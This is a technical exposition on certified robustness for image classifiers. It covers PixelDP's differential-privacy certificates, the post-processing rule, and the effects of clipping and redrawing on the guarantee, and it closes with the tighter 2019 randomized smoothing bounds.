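PixelDP can also report the largest radius it can certify for each image, instead of using a radius fixed in advance. With the noise fixed, a smaller radius gives a smaller ε. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the reported radius is the largest L for which some ε ≤ 1 and some δ satisfy both the certificate condition and the classical formula for σ, with the sensitivity multiplied by L.

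For L = 0.1, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and sensitivity 1, the formula gives σ ≈ 0.254. Suppose the network runs with this noise on an image with two possible labels, and there is no sampling error. If the top label's average score is 0.80, the search gives a certified radius of about 0.060. A score of 0.95 gives 0.124. A perfect score of 1 gives only 0.145, because the classical formula does not hold for ε above 1, so certifying a larger radius requires more noise.

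### Why averaging need not be private

Running a private mechanism repeatedly on the same input weakens its privacy, because each run reveals a little more. Someone who sees the average of enough runs can tell two neighbouring images apart. Under the simplest composition rule, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values. After 300 runs at ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε would be 300 and δ would be 15, which would guarantee nothing because δ is above 1.

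This does not harm the certificate. The lemma compares the true averages at x and x′, which are properties of a single run's distribution and do not depend on how many times the network is run. Running it 300 times only gives a better estimate of those averages. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore do not apply any composition rule or claim that the averaged prediction is private.

The attacker already knows the image, having altered it, and only wants to change the label, so extra runs of PixelDP do not weaken the robustness guarantee. If PixelDP had to hide the image from someone who sees its answers, each extra run would weaken its privacy guarantee.

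### Accuracy with the noise added

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets: ImageNet, MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). For ImageNet, they placed a small noise-adding network in front of Google's Inception-v3, which has 48 layers and 23 million parameters. The CIFAR and SVHN networks had 36 million parameters.

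Lecuyer and colleagues also trained each network with noise. The certificate does not require this, but they found that certified accuracy was otherwise close to zero, because a network trained without noise cannot recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5 in the 1-norm, PixelDP's certificate for Laplace noise reaches a certified accuracy of 55.7% if the network was trained with noise, and 10.6%, hardly better than guessing among ten labels, if it was not.

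For each dataset they built networks with different amounts of noise. The construction bound is the perturbation radius, in the 2-norm and with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which the noise gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. These are the shares of ordinary, unattacked test images that each network classified correctly:

| Dataset | No defence | Construction bound 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
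| ImageNet | 77.5% | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.6% | 62.4% | 44.3% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 93.1% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |

(For CIFAR-10 at a bound of 1.0, the running text of the paper has 37.7% instead of 44.3%. That is the ImageNet figure, so it is probably a slip.)

With a bound of 1.0 and a sensitivity of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.5, which is two and a half times the full range of a pixel. With this much noise, the MNIST network does no better than chance. With a bound of 0.1, accuracy on ImageNet falls by about nine percentage points, which was a reasonable loss for the first guarantees anyone had given on that dataset.

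### How much PixelDP could certify

On ImageNet, the network with a construction bound of 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% for changes of less than 0.09 in the 2-norm. The network with a bound of 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2. The paper's summary rounds the first result to 60% for attacks "up to 0.1", which seems too generous. Slides from the conference talk by Lecuyer and colleagues list a network with the same 68% accuracy, though they label its bound 0.25. Its certified accuracy is 63% at a radius of 0.05 and zero at 0.1.

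A radius of 0.09 is small for a photograph with 268,203 values. The smallest step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, and an attacker limited to 0.09 could change only about 500 of the values by one step each. Changing every value by one step, roughly what the attack on the panda did, has a 2-norm of about 2.0, more than twenty times the certified radius. The slides also show an image of a giant panda that undefended Inception labels "teddy bear" after a change of 0.52. The ImageNet certificates were valid but did not cover the attacks that had made adversarial examples famous.

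Adding more noise increased the number of images certified at large radii but reduced it at small ones. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, the one with a bound of 0.03 certified the most images up to a radius of 0.03, the one with a bound of 0.1 certified the most from there to about 0.14, and the one with a bound of 0.3 certified the most above that. The change at about 0.14 is close to 0.145, the largest radius the Gaussian formula allows for the network with a bound of 0.1.

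PixelDP can use Laplace or Gaussian noise against attacks bounded in the 1-norm, and Lecuyer and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10. With a construction bound of 0.1, PixelDP certified 73% of the images at a radius of 0.19 using Laplace noise and 65.4% using Gaussian noise. With a bound of 0.3, Gaussian noise did better by about 1.5 percentage points.

These numbers are now of historical interest. In the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, PixelDP's Laplace certificate falls from 55.7% at a radius of 0.5 to 33.2% at 1.0, while a 2020 method that uses uniform noise certifies 59.4% at 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 82.0% for its own method, but that method replaces the network with a local linear approximation, so the figure may not be directly comparable.

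### PixelDP under attack

Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack, so a real attack may do less damage. To measure the actual damage, Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images per experiment with Carlini and Wagner's method, then one of the strongest known. That attack follows the network's gradient, the direction in which a small change does the most harm. Random noise makes the gradient erratic, so a defence can look strong only because the attack fails to find harmful changes. To reduce this problem, they averaged the gradient over 20 draws of the noise at each step.

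Attacks of size 0.5 in the 2-norm reduced undefended Inception to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP version with a bound of 0.1 stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, the undefended network got nothing right and the PixelDP version got 30% right. A better attack could lower these accuracies, so they are not guarantees. But attacks of size 0.5 still failed on most images when the certified radius was only 0.09, which suggests that the proof was much looser than necessary. Sharper proofs in 2019 confirmed this.

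The strongest defence without a proof was the Madry model, named after the group that trained it. It was trained to classify attacked versions of every training image. On unattacked CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 87.3% and PixelDP's was 87.0%. The two were also about equal under 2-norm attacks up to a size of 1.2, but that comparison favours PixelDP because the Madry model was trained against ∞-norm attacks. Under ∞-norm attacks, the Madry model was more accurate. At a size of 0.01, PixelDP's accuracy was 69%, eight points lower than the Madry model's. At 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy was 0% and the Madry model's was 22%.

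PixelDP can also withhold predictions that it cannot certify. When it made predictions only for images with a certified radius of at least 0.05, it kept more than 60% of the images and classified 93.9% of those correctly. Under attacks of size up to 1.1, its predictions were up to ten percentage points more accurate than the Madry model's. However, the Madry model was tested on every image, including the hard ones PixelDP skipped, and skipping hard images improves any classifier's accuracy. PixelDP's advantage is that its reason for skipping an image is backed by a proof. This may justify leaving some images unclassified in applications where a person can handle the uncertain cases.

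The only certified competitor in the tests was Wong and Kolter's SVHN network, which Lecuyer and colleagues call RobustOpt. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 79.6%, compared with 93.1% for PixelDP with a bound of 0.1. Under 2-norm attacks of size 0.5, RobustOpt fell below 20% while PixelDP stayed above 55%. Much of this gap comes from network size. PixelDP used a 28-layer network, while RobustOpt had two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units because its training method could not handle much larger networks. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of a proof that scales to larger networks, but it is little evidence of which proof is tighter on the same network.

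In the ∞-norm, for which Wong and Kolter had designed their method, PixelDP was slightly ahead at an attack size of 0.015 (58.8% against 57.1%) and behind at 0.03 (22.8% against 32.7%). Its certificates were much further behind. Changing each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a 2-norm change of √784 × 0.1, or 2.8, so a 2-norm certificate needs a radius of at least 2.8 to cover an ∞-norm attack of that size. PixelDP's MNIST network with a bound of 0.3 certified 65% of images at a radius of 0.39. Lecuyer and colleagues concluded that the ∞-norm needed its own mechanisms. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), however, other researchers have since reached state-of-the-art ∞-norm results by converting the stronger 2-norm certificates that came after PixelDP.

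### The cost of a certificate

Unlike Wong and Kolter's method, which needs extra computation in training, PixelDP needs it mainly in prediction. On CIFAR-10, a training step took 0.66 seconds with the noise and 0.65 without it. A single run of the finished network took 0.01 seconds, but certifying a prediction typically needed about 300 runs and 0.42 seconds, 42 times as long. Predicting the top label without a certificate needed only 25 runs and took about three times as long as a normal prediction. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them, but the total computation stays the same.

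Later methods that certify by averaging over noise need even more runs, because they aim for larger radii and higher confidence. *LipNeXt* (2026), which argues for certificates without randomness, says these methods usually need thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image and typically keep the false-certificate rate below 0.1%.

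## Post-processing: how the guarantee passes through clipping and other output maps

PixelDP certifies the predictions of Inception-v3 without analysing its 48 layers. It can do this because of the post-processing rule, which says that no computation on a differentially private output can make it less private. The computation can be as complicated as we like, as long as it doesn't use the original input again.

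### The proof

Let M be (ε, δ)-differentially private for inputs within the perturbation radius, and let g be a fixed function that someone applies to M's output. Pick any set T of final outputs. The preimage g⁻¹(T) is the set of all outputs of M that g sends into T. The final output lands in T exactly when M's output lands in the preimage, so

$$\Pr[g(M(x))\in T]=\Pr[M(x)\in g^{-1}(T)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in g^{-1}(T)]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(x'))\in T]+\delta .$$

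The middle step applies the privacy inequality to S = g⁻¹(T). The inequality holds for every set S, so g can be any measurable function, which includes every function in a real program. For example, if M adds noise to a pixel and g reports "bright" for values of 0.5 or more, the preimage of "bright" is the set of all numbers from 0.5 upwards.

The later step may also flip coins of its own. Write c for the coin flips and g_c for the fixed function that they select. The argument above works for each c separately, and averaging over c gives

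$$\Pr[g_c(M(x))\in T]=\mathbb{E}_c\Pr[M(x)\in g_c^{-1}(T)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_c\Pr[M(x')\in g_c^{-1}(T)]+\delta .$$

This argument assumes that the coins have the same distribution for x and x′ and are independent of the noise inside M. A program can easily violate independence by accident, for example by restarting its random number generator from the same seed. A later step can then draw the same noise again and subtract it, which recovers x exactly.

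*Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) states that the post-processing function must be data-independent for the guarantee to hold. In PixelDP, the data are the photograph submitted for classification, so the network's trained weights count as constants.

### The same rule for Rényi divergence

A bound on Rényi divergence doesn't involve sets S, so we need a different argument to show that it survives post-processing. We use the data-processing inequality, which is the fact that applying the same map to two distributions never increases the divergence between them. The divergence depends on the ratio of P's probability to Q's at each output. When g merges two outputs into one, the new ratio is a weighted average of the two old ones. The definition raises each ratio to a power α > 1. For such powers, the power of an average is at most the average of the powers,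 so merging never increases the total.

Suppose three outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 under P, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under Q. The divergence of order 2 is

$$\ln\!\left(\frac{0.3^2}{0.1}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.3}+\frac{0.6^2}{0.6}\right)\approx 0.43 .$$

A map that merges the first output with the last lowers the divergence to 0.17. One that merges the first two lowers it to 0, because P and Q differ only in how they split a probability of 0.4 between those two outputs. The proof for fixed maps also covers random maps, because a random map is a fixed function of the output and some independent coin flips. Adding the coin flips to the output leaves the divergence unchanged, since they have the same distribution under P and Q.

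### What may follow the noise

Clipping a noisy pixel to the range from 0 to 1 and rounding it to one of the 256 levels of an 8-bit image are both fixed functions. The same is true of softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and arg max, which returns the label with the highest score. Each noisy run in PixelDP therefore has the same ε and δ whether it returns softmax scores or a single vote.

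A denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from images, also preserves the guarantee, because it receives only the noisy image. If two photographs happen to produce the same noisy image, the denoiser returns the same result for both, so nobody can tell from the result which photograph was the original. Denoising helps the classifier by making the noisy image look more like a typical photograph, but the certificate holds regardless of how well the denoiser does this.

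The later layers do not need noise of their own. Lecuyer and colleagues discuss an earlier defence that added randomness to every layer of a network, and point out that the right amount at a single layer is enough.

### Where PixelDP puts the noise

The sensitivity of the computation before the noise layer sets the amount of noise, and everything after the layer is post-processing. The designer chooses where to put the layer, and Lecuyer and colleagues describe four options.

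The simplest place to add noise is the image itself. The function before the noise then returns its input unchanged, so its sensitivity is 1 and doesn't need to be calculated.

Noise can also follow the network's first layer, which is usually linear: it multiplies the image by a matrix W of weights. Its sensitivity is a norm of that matrix. With changes to the image measured in the 1-norm, it is the largest 1-norm of any column for Laplace noise and the largest 2-norm of any column for Gaussian noise. With changes measured in the 2-norm, it is the largest singular value, the most by which W can stretch a vector. For

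$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

these sensitivities are 7, 5 and about 5.06. For the ∞-norm the exact value is hard to compute, and Lecuyer and colleagues fall back on cruder upper limits. That is one reason why PixelDP's ∞-norm certificates were weak.

Training can make the effect of fixed-size noise negligible by enlarging the weights before it. The sensitivity grows with those weights, and the guarantee is lost. PixelDP therefore keeps the sensitivity at or below 1, either by rescaling the columns of W or by projecting W back after each step. The layers after the noise train as usual.

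Adding the noise deeper in the network requires a bound on the combined sensitivity of the layers before it. The product of the layers' sensitivities is always a valid bound, and a ReLU contributes a factor of only 1, but the product can be far above the true sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has sensitivity 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined sensitivity is 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, does not seem to allow a useful bound. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend adding the noise early, where the sensitivity is easy to bound, and treating the rest of the network as post-processing.

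For ImageNet, they moved the noise from the classifier to a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. They trained the auto-encoder with noise after its first convolution and placed it in front of Inception-v3. They kept Inception's structure but fine-tuned its weights for 20,000 steps on the auto-encoder's output, with the auto-encoder fixed. The guarantee comes entirely from the auto-encoder, so its designer doesn't need to know which classifier will follow. The auto-encoder is also much smaller than Inception and much faster to train, which made an ImageNet experiment practical.

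### Clipping before the noise and clipping after it

Clipping appears on both sides of the noise and does a different job on each.

Clipping values before adding noise limits the sensitivity. If a payroll office caps each salary at 200,000 before adding them up, one extra person changes the total by at most 200,000, and the office can calibrate its noise to that. Casacuberta and colleagues describe clamping each record like this as the usual way to enforce bounds on a sum. Private training of neural networks also depends on clipping. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) note in *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* that computing a function's sensitivity is NP-hard in general (no fast method is known), and that clipping gradients before adding noise avoids the computation by imposing a limit on the sensitivity.

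Clipping only the noisy total would not help, because the office would still have to choose the noise without a limit on any single salary. Post-processing cannot create a guarantee that the first step lacks.

Clipping to a fixed range before adding noise never raises the sensitivity, because clipping two numbers to the same range can't move them further apart. It lowers the sensitivity only if the function's output could otherwise change by more than the width of the range. Suppose a layer multiplies a pixel by 10 and the perturbation radius is 0.2. The output can change by 2, but by at most 1 after a clip to [0, 1], so half the noise gives the same guarantee. With a radius of 0.05, the output changes by at most 0.5, and the clip doesn't lower the sensitivity.

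Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give the general rule for applying a fixed map f to the input before a private mechanism. The guarantee for x and x′ is the mechanism's guarantee for f(x) and f(x′), so it depends only on the distance between the mapped inputs.

### One clipped pixel

How much does clipping after the noise improve the guarantee? Take one pixel with brightness in [0, 1], Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and a perturbation radius of 0.2. For the neighbouring inputs 0.2 and 0, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities at output t is

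$$\frac{t^2-(t-0.2)^2}{2\times 0.25^2}=3.2\,t-0.32 .$$

It is 2.88 at t = 1 and keeps growing with t, so no finite ε works with δ = 0, as always with Gaussian noise.

Clipping to [0, 1] moves every output above 1 to exactly 1. That output then has probability Φ(−3.2) on input 0.2 and Φ(−4) on input 0, and

$$\ln\frac{\Phi(-3.2)}{\Phi(-4)}\approx\ln\frac{0.000687}{0.0000317}\approx 3.08 .$$

This is slightly more than the 2.88 just below 1, because clipping maps all outputs beyond 1 to 1, and the ratios there are larger. No other pair of neighbouring inputs gives a larger ratio. Moving both inputs towards 1 lowers the ratio at output 1 (its logarithm is 1.62 for 0.5 and 0.7), and by symmetry the inputs 1 and 0.8 reach the same 3.08 at output 0. The clipped mechanism therefore satisfies pure differential privacy with ε ≈ 3.08.

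Hu, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Amplification for the Gaussian Mechanism via Bounded Support*, call this output distribution a rectified Gaussian and use the data-processing inequality to show that its Rényi divergences are no larger than those of the unclipped noise. For our pixel, the bound from the unclipped noise is 0.32α at order α. From order 10 upwards, this bound must be loose because it exceeds the pure ε of 3.08, which limits the divergence at every order. At order 2, clipping reduces the divergence between the outputs for inputs 0 and 0.2 only from 0.640 to 0.632.

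By some measures, such as total variation distance, clipping does not improve the guarantee. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outputs, and it equals the smallest δ that works with ε = 0. For Gaussian noise, the set with the largest difference contains all outputs on one side of the midpoint between the two inputs. For inputs 0 and 0.2, the midpoint is 0.1 and the distance is 2Φ(0.4) − 1, or about 0.311. Clipping to [0, 1] leaves the distance unchanged because both inputs, and therefore their midpoint, lie in that range, so the clipped output still shows which side of the midpoint the noisy value fell on.

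The same reasoning extends to larger ε. At ε = 1 the best set starts at 0.4125, where the log-ratio equals 1, and δ is about 0.063 with or without the clip. Clipping doesn't change δ for any ε up to 2.88, because it removes only the last part of the tail. At ε = 3.08, δ is about 0.00005 for the unclipped mechanism and zero for the clipped one.

A coarser map can discard more. These are the worst cases over all neighbouring inputs in [0, 1]:

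| Step after the noise | Smallest ε with δ = 0 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | no finite value | 0.311 |
| Clip to [0, 1] | 3.08 | 0.311 |
| Clip and round to 256 levels | 3.07 | 0.311 |
| Round to 0 or 1 | 1.62 | 0.311 |

Rounding to 0 or 1 protects some pairs better. For inputs 0 and 0.2, the total variation distance drops to 0.092. But inputs 0.4 and 0.6 lie on either side of the rounding threshold, and their distance remains 0.311.

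The improvement also depends on where the input lies. Hu and colleagues used a guarantee that compares one fixed dataset only with its own neighbours, and a certificate for one photograph requires nothing more. For a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 and its neighbours, clipping lowers ε from 3.08 to about 2.19. Values inside a network, unlike pixels, may lie far outside the clipping range. The clipped output is then nearly always the same endpoint and reveals almost nothing on average. In training on CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues clipped or otherwise bounded the noisy gradients and reduced ε for individual datasets by more than 30% at equal accuracy.

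Clipping gives a single pixel a finite pure ε, but ε is much larger for whole images. An attacker with a 2-norm budget of 0.2 can change all 784 pixels of an all-black MNIST image by about 0.007 each. Each pixel then adds about 0.12 to the log-ratio of an all-white output, which brings ε to about 95. The inherited guarantee with a positive δ therefore remains the useful one for images. It holds for any network that follows, so it does not become tighter when a particular network discards information.

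Clipping also biases the output. Half of all draws for a black pixel are negative and become 0, an effect that *Differential Privacy Via a Truncated and Normalized Laplace Mechanism* (2019) calls pooling. The other half stay positive, so the average output is about 0.10 for a black pixel and about 0.90 for a white one. *Bounded and Unbiased Composite Differential Privacy* (2023) criticises post-processing methods in general for this kind of bias, which is a legitimate concern for statisticians who publish counts. The lost contrast matters less for a classifier because training can adapt to it, and the certificate remains valid.

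### Redrawing until the value fits

Instead of clipping, one can throw away any value outside the range and draw again until one falls inside. The result also lies in [0, 1], but each new draw uses the original input, so this is not post-processing. (The names are a trap. Holohan, Braghin and colleagues (2018), in *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, use "truncation" for clipping, while *Statistical Properties of Sanitized Results from Differentially Private Laplace Mechanism* (2016) uses it for redrawing.)

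The trouble is that the share of discarded draws depends on the input. Take the earlier pixel with Laplace noise of scale 0.2, a perturbation radius of 0.1 and ε = 0.5. On input 0 about 50% of the draws fall outside [0, 1], and on input 0.1 about 31% do. Discarding them scales up the remaining density by a factor of 1/0.497 for input 0 and 1/0.691 for input 0.1. The ratio of the two densities at output 0 was e^0.5, and it becomes

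$$e^{0.5}\times\frac{0.691}{0.497}\approx 2.29\approx e^{0.83}.$$

So redrawing raises ε from 0.5 to 0.83, while clipping leaves it at 0.5. Holohan and colleagues derive the noise scale that restores the intended ε. They also name a published classifier that does not satisfy differential privacy because its designers redrew values without increasing the noise. Others had been too cautious and assumed that redrawing doubles ε, when the increase is usually smaller.

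Gaussian noise can give the opposite result. *Truncated Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms of RDP* (2023) reports a proof that redrawing Gaussian values keeps the Rényi bound for every interval, whereas redrawing Laplace values keeps it only for some. For the Gaussian pixel above, redrawing gives a pure ε of about 2.43, better than the 3.08 from clipping. That figure needed its own calculation because, as Hu and colleagues point out, processing a Gaussian output cannot produce the redrawn distribution. The post-processing property therefore does not guarantee that redrawing preserves privacy.

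### Predicting a number

For a regression network, which predicts a number rather than a label, the bound on expected outputs can limit how far an attacker moves the average prediction. If δ is above 0, the output must be bounded for this to work. Lecuyer and colleagues suggest either using Laplace noise, which has δ = 0 and so needs no limit on the output, or clipping predictions to a wide range and choosing a small δ. Clipping happens after the noise is added, so it doesn't change ε or δ, but the certificate then applies to the average of the clipped predictions.

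For outputs between a and b, with a ≤ 0 ≤ b, split the prediction A into a positive part A₊ and a negative part A₋, so that A = A₊ − A₋. For neighbouring inputs x and x′,

$$\mathbb{E}[A(x')]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_+(x)]-e^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A_-(x)]+b\,\delta-e^{-\varepsilon}a\,\delta ,$$

and a matching inequality gives the lower limit. Suppose a network predicts temperatures, clipped to between −50 and 50 °C, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001. If the average prediction is 20 °C and no single run goes below zero, the average on a neighbouring input lies between about 18.0 and 22.2 °C.

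These limits depend on where the scale has its zero, because the factor e^ε multiplies the prediction itself. In kelvins the same prediction is 293, and a factor of e^0.1 alone would allow a rise of 31 degrees. If no run predicts less than 15 °C, the designer can tighten the limits by measuring temperatures from there, since subtracting a constant from every prediction is post-processing. The average prediction is then 5 degrees above the new zero, and the limits become about 19.4 and 20.6 °C for the same network and noise.

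### Where the rule fails

Every failure comes from a later step that depends on the original input by some other route than the noisy output.

Skip connections are the most obvious case. Many networks have them: they carry values past one or more layers and feed them in further on. If one starts before the noise layer and ends after it, the later layers receive the exact values next to the noisy ones. They could ignore the noise and classify the original image, so no guarantee remains. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore rule out such connections. Skip connections that start after the noise are harmless, and the residual networks that PixelDP used for CIFAR-10 are full of them. (If the extra route carries noise of its own, a guarantee survives, but at a higher cost in ε and δ.)

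Image standardisation breaks the calculation less visibly. This common first step subtracts an image's average brightness from each pixel and divides by the standard deviation of its pixels. Take a grey image of 10,000 pixels with a faint texture, half of the pixels 0.001 above the average and half 0.001 below. Reversing the texture changes the image by 0.2 in the 2-norm. After standardisation the pixels are 1 and −1, so the same reversal changes the image by 200. A fainter texture would be magnified more, so no fixed amount of noise is enough. The PixelDP paper removed the step from its CIFAR and SVHN networks and found that the undefended networks became more accurate without it. Standardising the noisy image would have been safe if the average and standard deviation also came from the noisy image rather than the clean one, because post-processing can use only the noisy output.

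Clipping can fail in the same way if its thresholds come from the raw input. Suppose a program clips each noisy pixel to the range between the darkest and brightest pixels of the original. If the original is a uniform image of brightness 0.5, both thresholds are 0.5, so clipping sets every pixel to 0.5 and removes the noise. A slightly brighter uniform image also comes out unchanged, so anyone can tell the two apart with certainty, which forces δ up to 1. Thresholds fixed in advance or computed from the noisy image avoid this problem.

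The rule also assumes that the first step is private as implemented, as well as in theory. Casacuberta and colleagues describe Mironov's finding that Laplace noise in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can fail completely to protect privacy, because computers represent only some of the real numbers. His remedy, the Snapping Mechanism, rounds the noisy value coarsely and clamps it to a range. After ideal noise, both steps would be post-processing and would preserve the guarantee. Here they restore privacy with a slightly larger ε, which required a separate proof because the noisy value they start from is not private.

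### When ε is part of the output

So far, ε has been fixed before the mechanism runs. Some analysts instead set a minimum accuracy and relax the privacy guarantee until the results reach it. The final ε then depends on the data, and publishing it can reveal information about them. In *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) asked which privacy definitions for this setting still hold after post-processing. The same question would arise for a certified defence that chose its noise level separately for each image.

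Earlier definitions treated ε as a function of the output, which makes the post-processing rule hard to state. For example, a mechanism might release a noisy number together with the variance of its noise, where the variance determines an ε between 0.1 and 10. If someone discards the variance, the number alone no longer determines ε, and the only safe value is 10, even if the run achieved 0.1. Räisä and colleagues instead have the mechanism return both the result and its ε. Later steps may use both but cannot change the returned ε.

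With this change they proved that the pure version of the definition survives post-processing, at least for discrete and for continuous outputs. A popular relaxation does not. It lets the log-ratio of the output probabilities exceed the reported ε, as long as this happens with probability at most δ. A small example with a constant ε shows the problem. Let e^ε = 2 and δ = 0.01, and let a mechanism have these output probabilities:

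| Output | Input x | Input x′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Only output a has too large a ratio, and its probability is 0.01, so the mechanism satisfies the guarantee. Merging a and b gives an output with probability 0.41 on x and 0.20 on x′, a ratio of 2.05. The guarantee now fails because an output with probability 0.41 exceeds the limit. The ordinary (ε, δ) inequality still holds for the merged output, since 0.41 ≤ 2 × 0.20 + 0.01. This is because it applies δ to the probability of a whole set, regardless of which single outputs exceed the ratio limit.

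Räisä and colleagues show that a version based on Rényi divergence does survive. It requires, for neighbouring inputs x and x′ and a fixed order α > 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,\varepsilon)\sim M(x')}\!\left[e^{(1-\alpha)\varepsilon}\left(\frac{p_x(y,\varepsilon)}{p_{x'}(y,\varepsilon)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]\le 1 ,$$

where p_x and p_x′ are the probabilities or densities of the pair on the two inputs. If ε is constant, this is the usual Rényi bound. If it varies, a larger reported ε shrinks the first factor and so permits larger ratios for those outputs. The proof again uses the data-processing inequality. For the corresponding version of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, whether the rule holds is still unknown.

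## 2019: tighter certificates without differential privacy

PixelDP's ImageNet network withstood most attacks of size 0.5, but its certificates covered only attacks up to size 0.09. Much of that gap came from a loose proof. Two groups kept the noise and the averaging but replaced the privacy inequality with tighter bounds, and proved radii roughly three times as large for the same noise.

Both groups count the votes of a base classifier, which can be any network, on noisy copies of the image. Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. p_A is the probability that the classifier returns its most likely label on a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability that it returns the runner-up.

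### Where PixelDP's proof loses ground

Suppose an attacker moves the image by exactly σ in the 2-norm. Each (ε, δ) pair on the Gaussian curve then limits a label with probability p on the original image to e^ε p + δ on the altered one. These are the limits from three such pairs, next to the highest probability that any label can really reach:

| Probability on the original | ε = 0, δ = 0.383 | ε = 1, δ = 0.127 | ε = 2, δ = 0.021 | True maximum |
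|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.94 | no limit | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

No single pair gives a good limit in every row. PixelDP uses the same pair for both the top label and its rival, so at least one of the two limits is usually poor.

The classical Gaussian formula loosens the certificate more. For a change of size σ and ε = 1, it gives δ = 0.76, six times the exact value of 0.127. Privacy researchers built the formula for tiny values of δ, where a sixfold overestimate requires little extra noise, but PixelDP uses a δ of several per cent. The formula also requires ε ≤ 1, which limits PixelDP's radius to 0.57σ.

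Finally, PixelDP allows for both labels reaching their limits at once, which two labels often cannot do.

### A certificate from Rényi divergence

*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) started from PixelDP but used Rényi divergence to measure the gap between the distributions of the noisy images. For an input change of 2-norm L, the divergence of order α is αL²/(2σ²), and applying the base classifier cannot increase it.

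How much divergence does it take to change the winner? Let P be the distribution over labels on the original image, with p₁ and p₂ its two largest probabilities. Among all distributions Q with a different top label, the ones closest to P bring the two leading labels to a tie and scale all other labels by a common factor. Minimising the divergence over such Q gives

$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P)\;\ge\;-\ln\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\left(\tfrac12\big(p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}\big)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right).$$

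As long as αL²/(2σ²) stays below this value, the attacker cannot change the label. Solving for L and choosing the best order gives the certified radius

$$L=\sup_{\alpha>1}\left(-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\ln\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\left(\tfrac12\big(p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}\big)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)\right)^{1/2}.$$

If two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the closest Q with a tie is (0.5, 0.5). The radius is 1.01σ at order 2 but only 0.55σ at order 10. The best order is about 1.47, where the required divergence is 0.783 and the radius is 1.03σ. Trying many orders doesn't weaken the certificate, because the bound on the noise holds for all of them at once. The argument also doesn't need the classical Gaussian formula, because the divergence between two Gaussians has an exact expression.

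In simulations over many values of p₁ and p₂, the new radius was always larger than PixelDP's, and more than twice as large when the two probabilities were far apart, as they usually are in practice. Li and colleagues also introduced "stability training", which adds a penalty when the network's scores on an image and on a noisy copy differ. On CIFAR-10 they certified 65.6% of test images at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, compared with 58.7% for the best networks of Wong and colleagues, which were trained for provable robustness. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, they certified 69.0% of test images, compared with 74.6% for Wong and colleagues' method, but their accuracy on unattacked digits was 98.9%, compared with 81.4% for that method.

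For Laplace noise of scale λ and changes measured in the 1-norm, letting α go to infinity simplifies the radius to −λ ln(1 − p₁ + p₂). When p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this is 1.61λ, while PixelDP's condition gives 1.10λ. The privacy inequality also gives 1.61λ when applied only to the rival label. With ε = L/λ and δ = 0, it limits the rival's probability to 0.1e^ε, which reaches one half at ε = ln 5, or 1.61. PixelDP's radius is smaller because it also bounds the top label's probability separately.

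### The worst classifier is a half-space

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found the best possible radius for Gaussian noise. They also gave the method its present name, randomized smoothing, explaining that their analysis "does not involve differential privacy".

Let v be the attacker's change, X the noisy original image, and Y the noisy altered image. X and Y are Gaussians with the same spread, and their centres are ‖v‖ apart. Suppose we know only that the base classifier labels X "panda" with probability p_A. The worst case is then a classifier whose "panda" region contains X with probability p_A and Y with the lowest possible probability.

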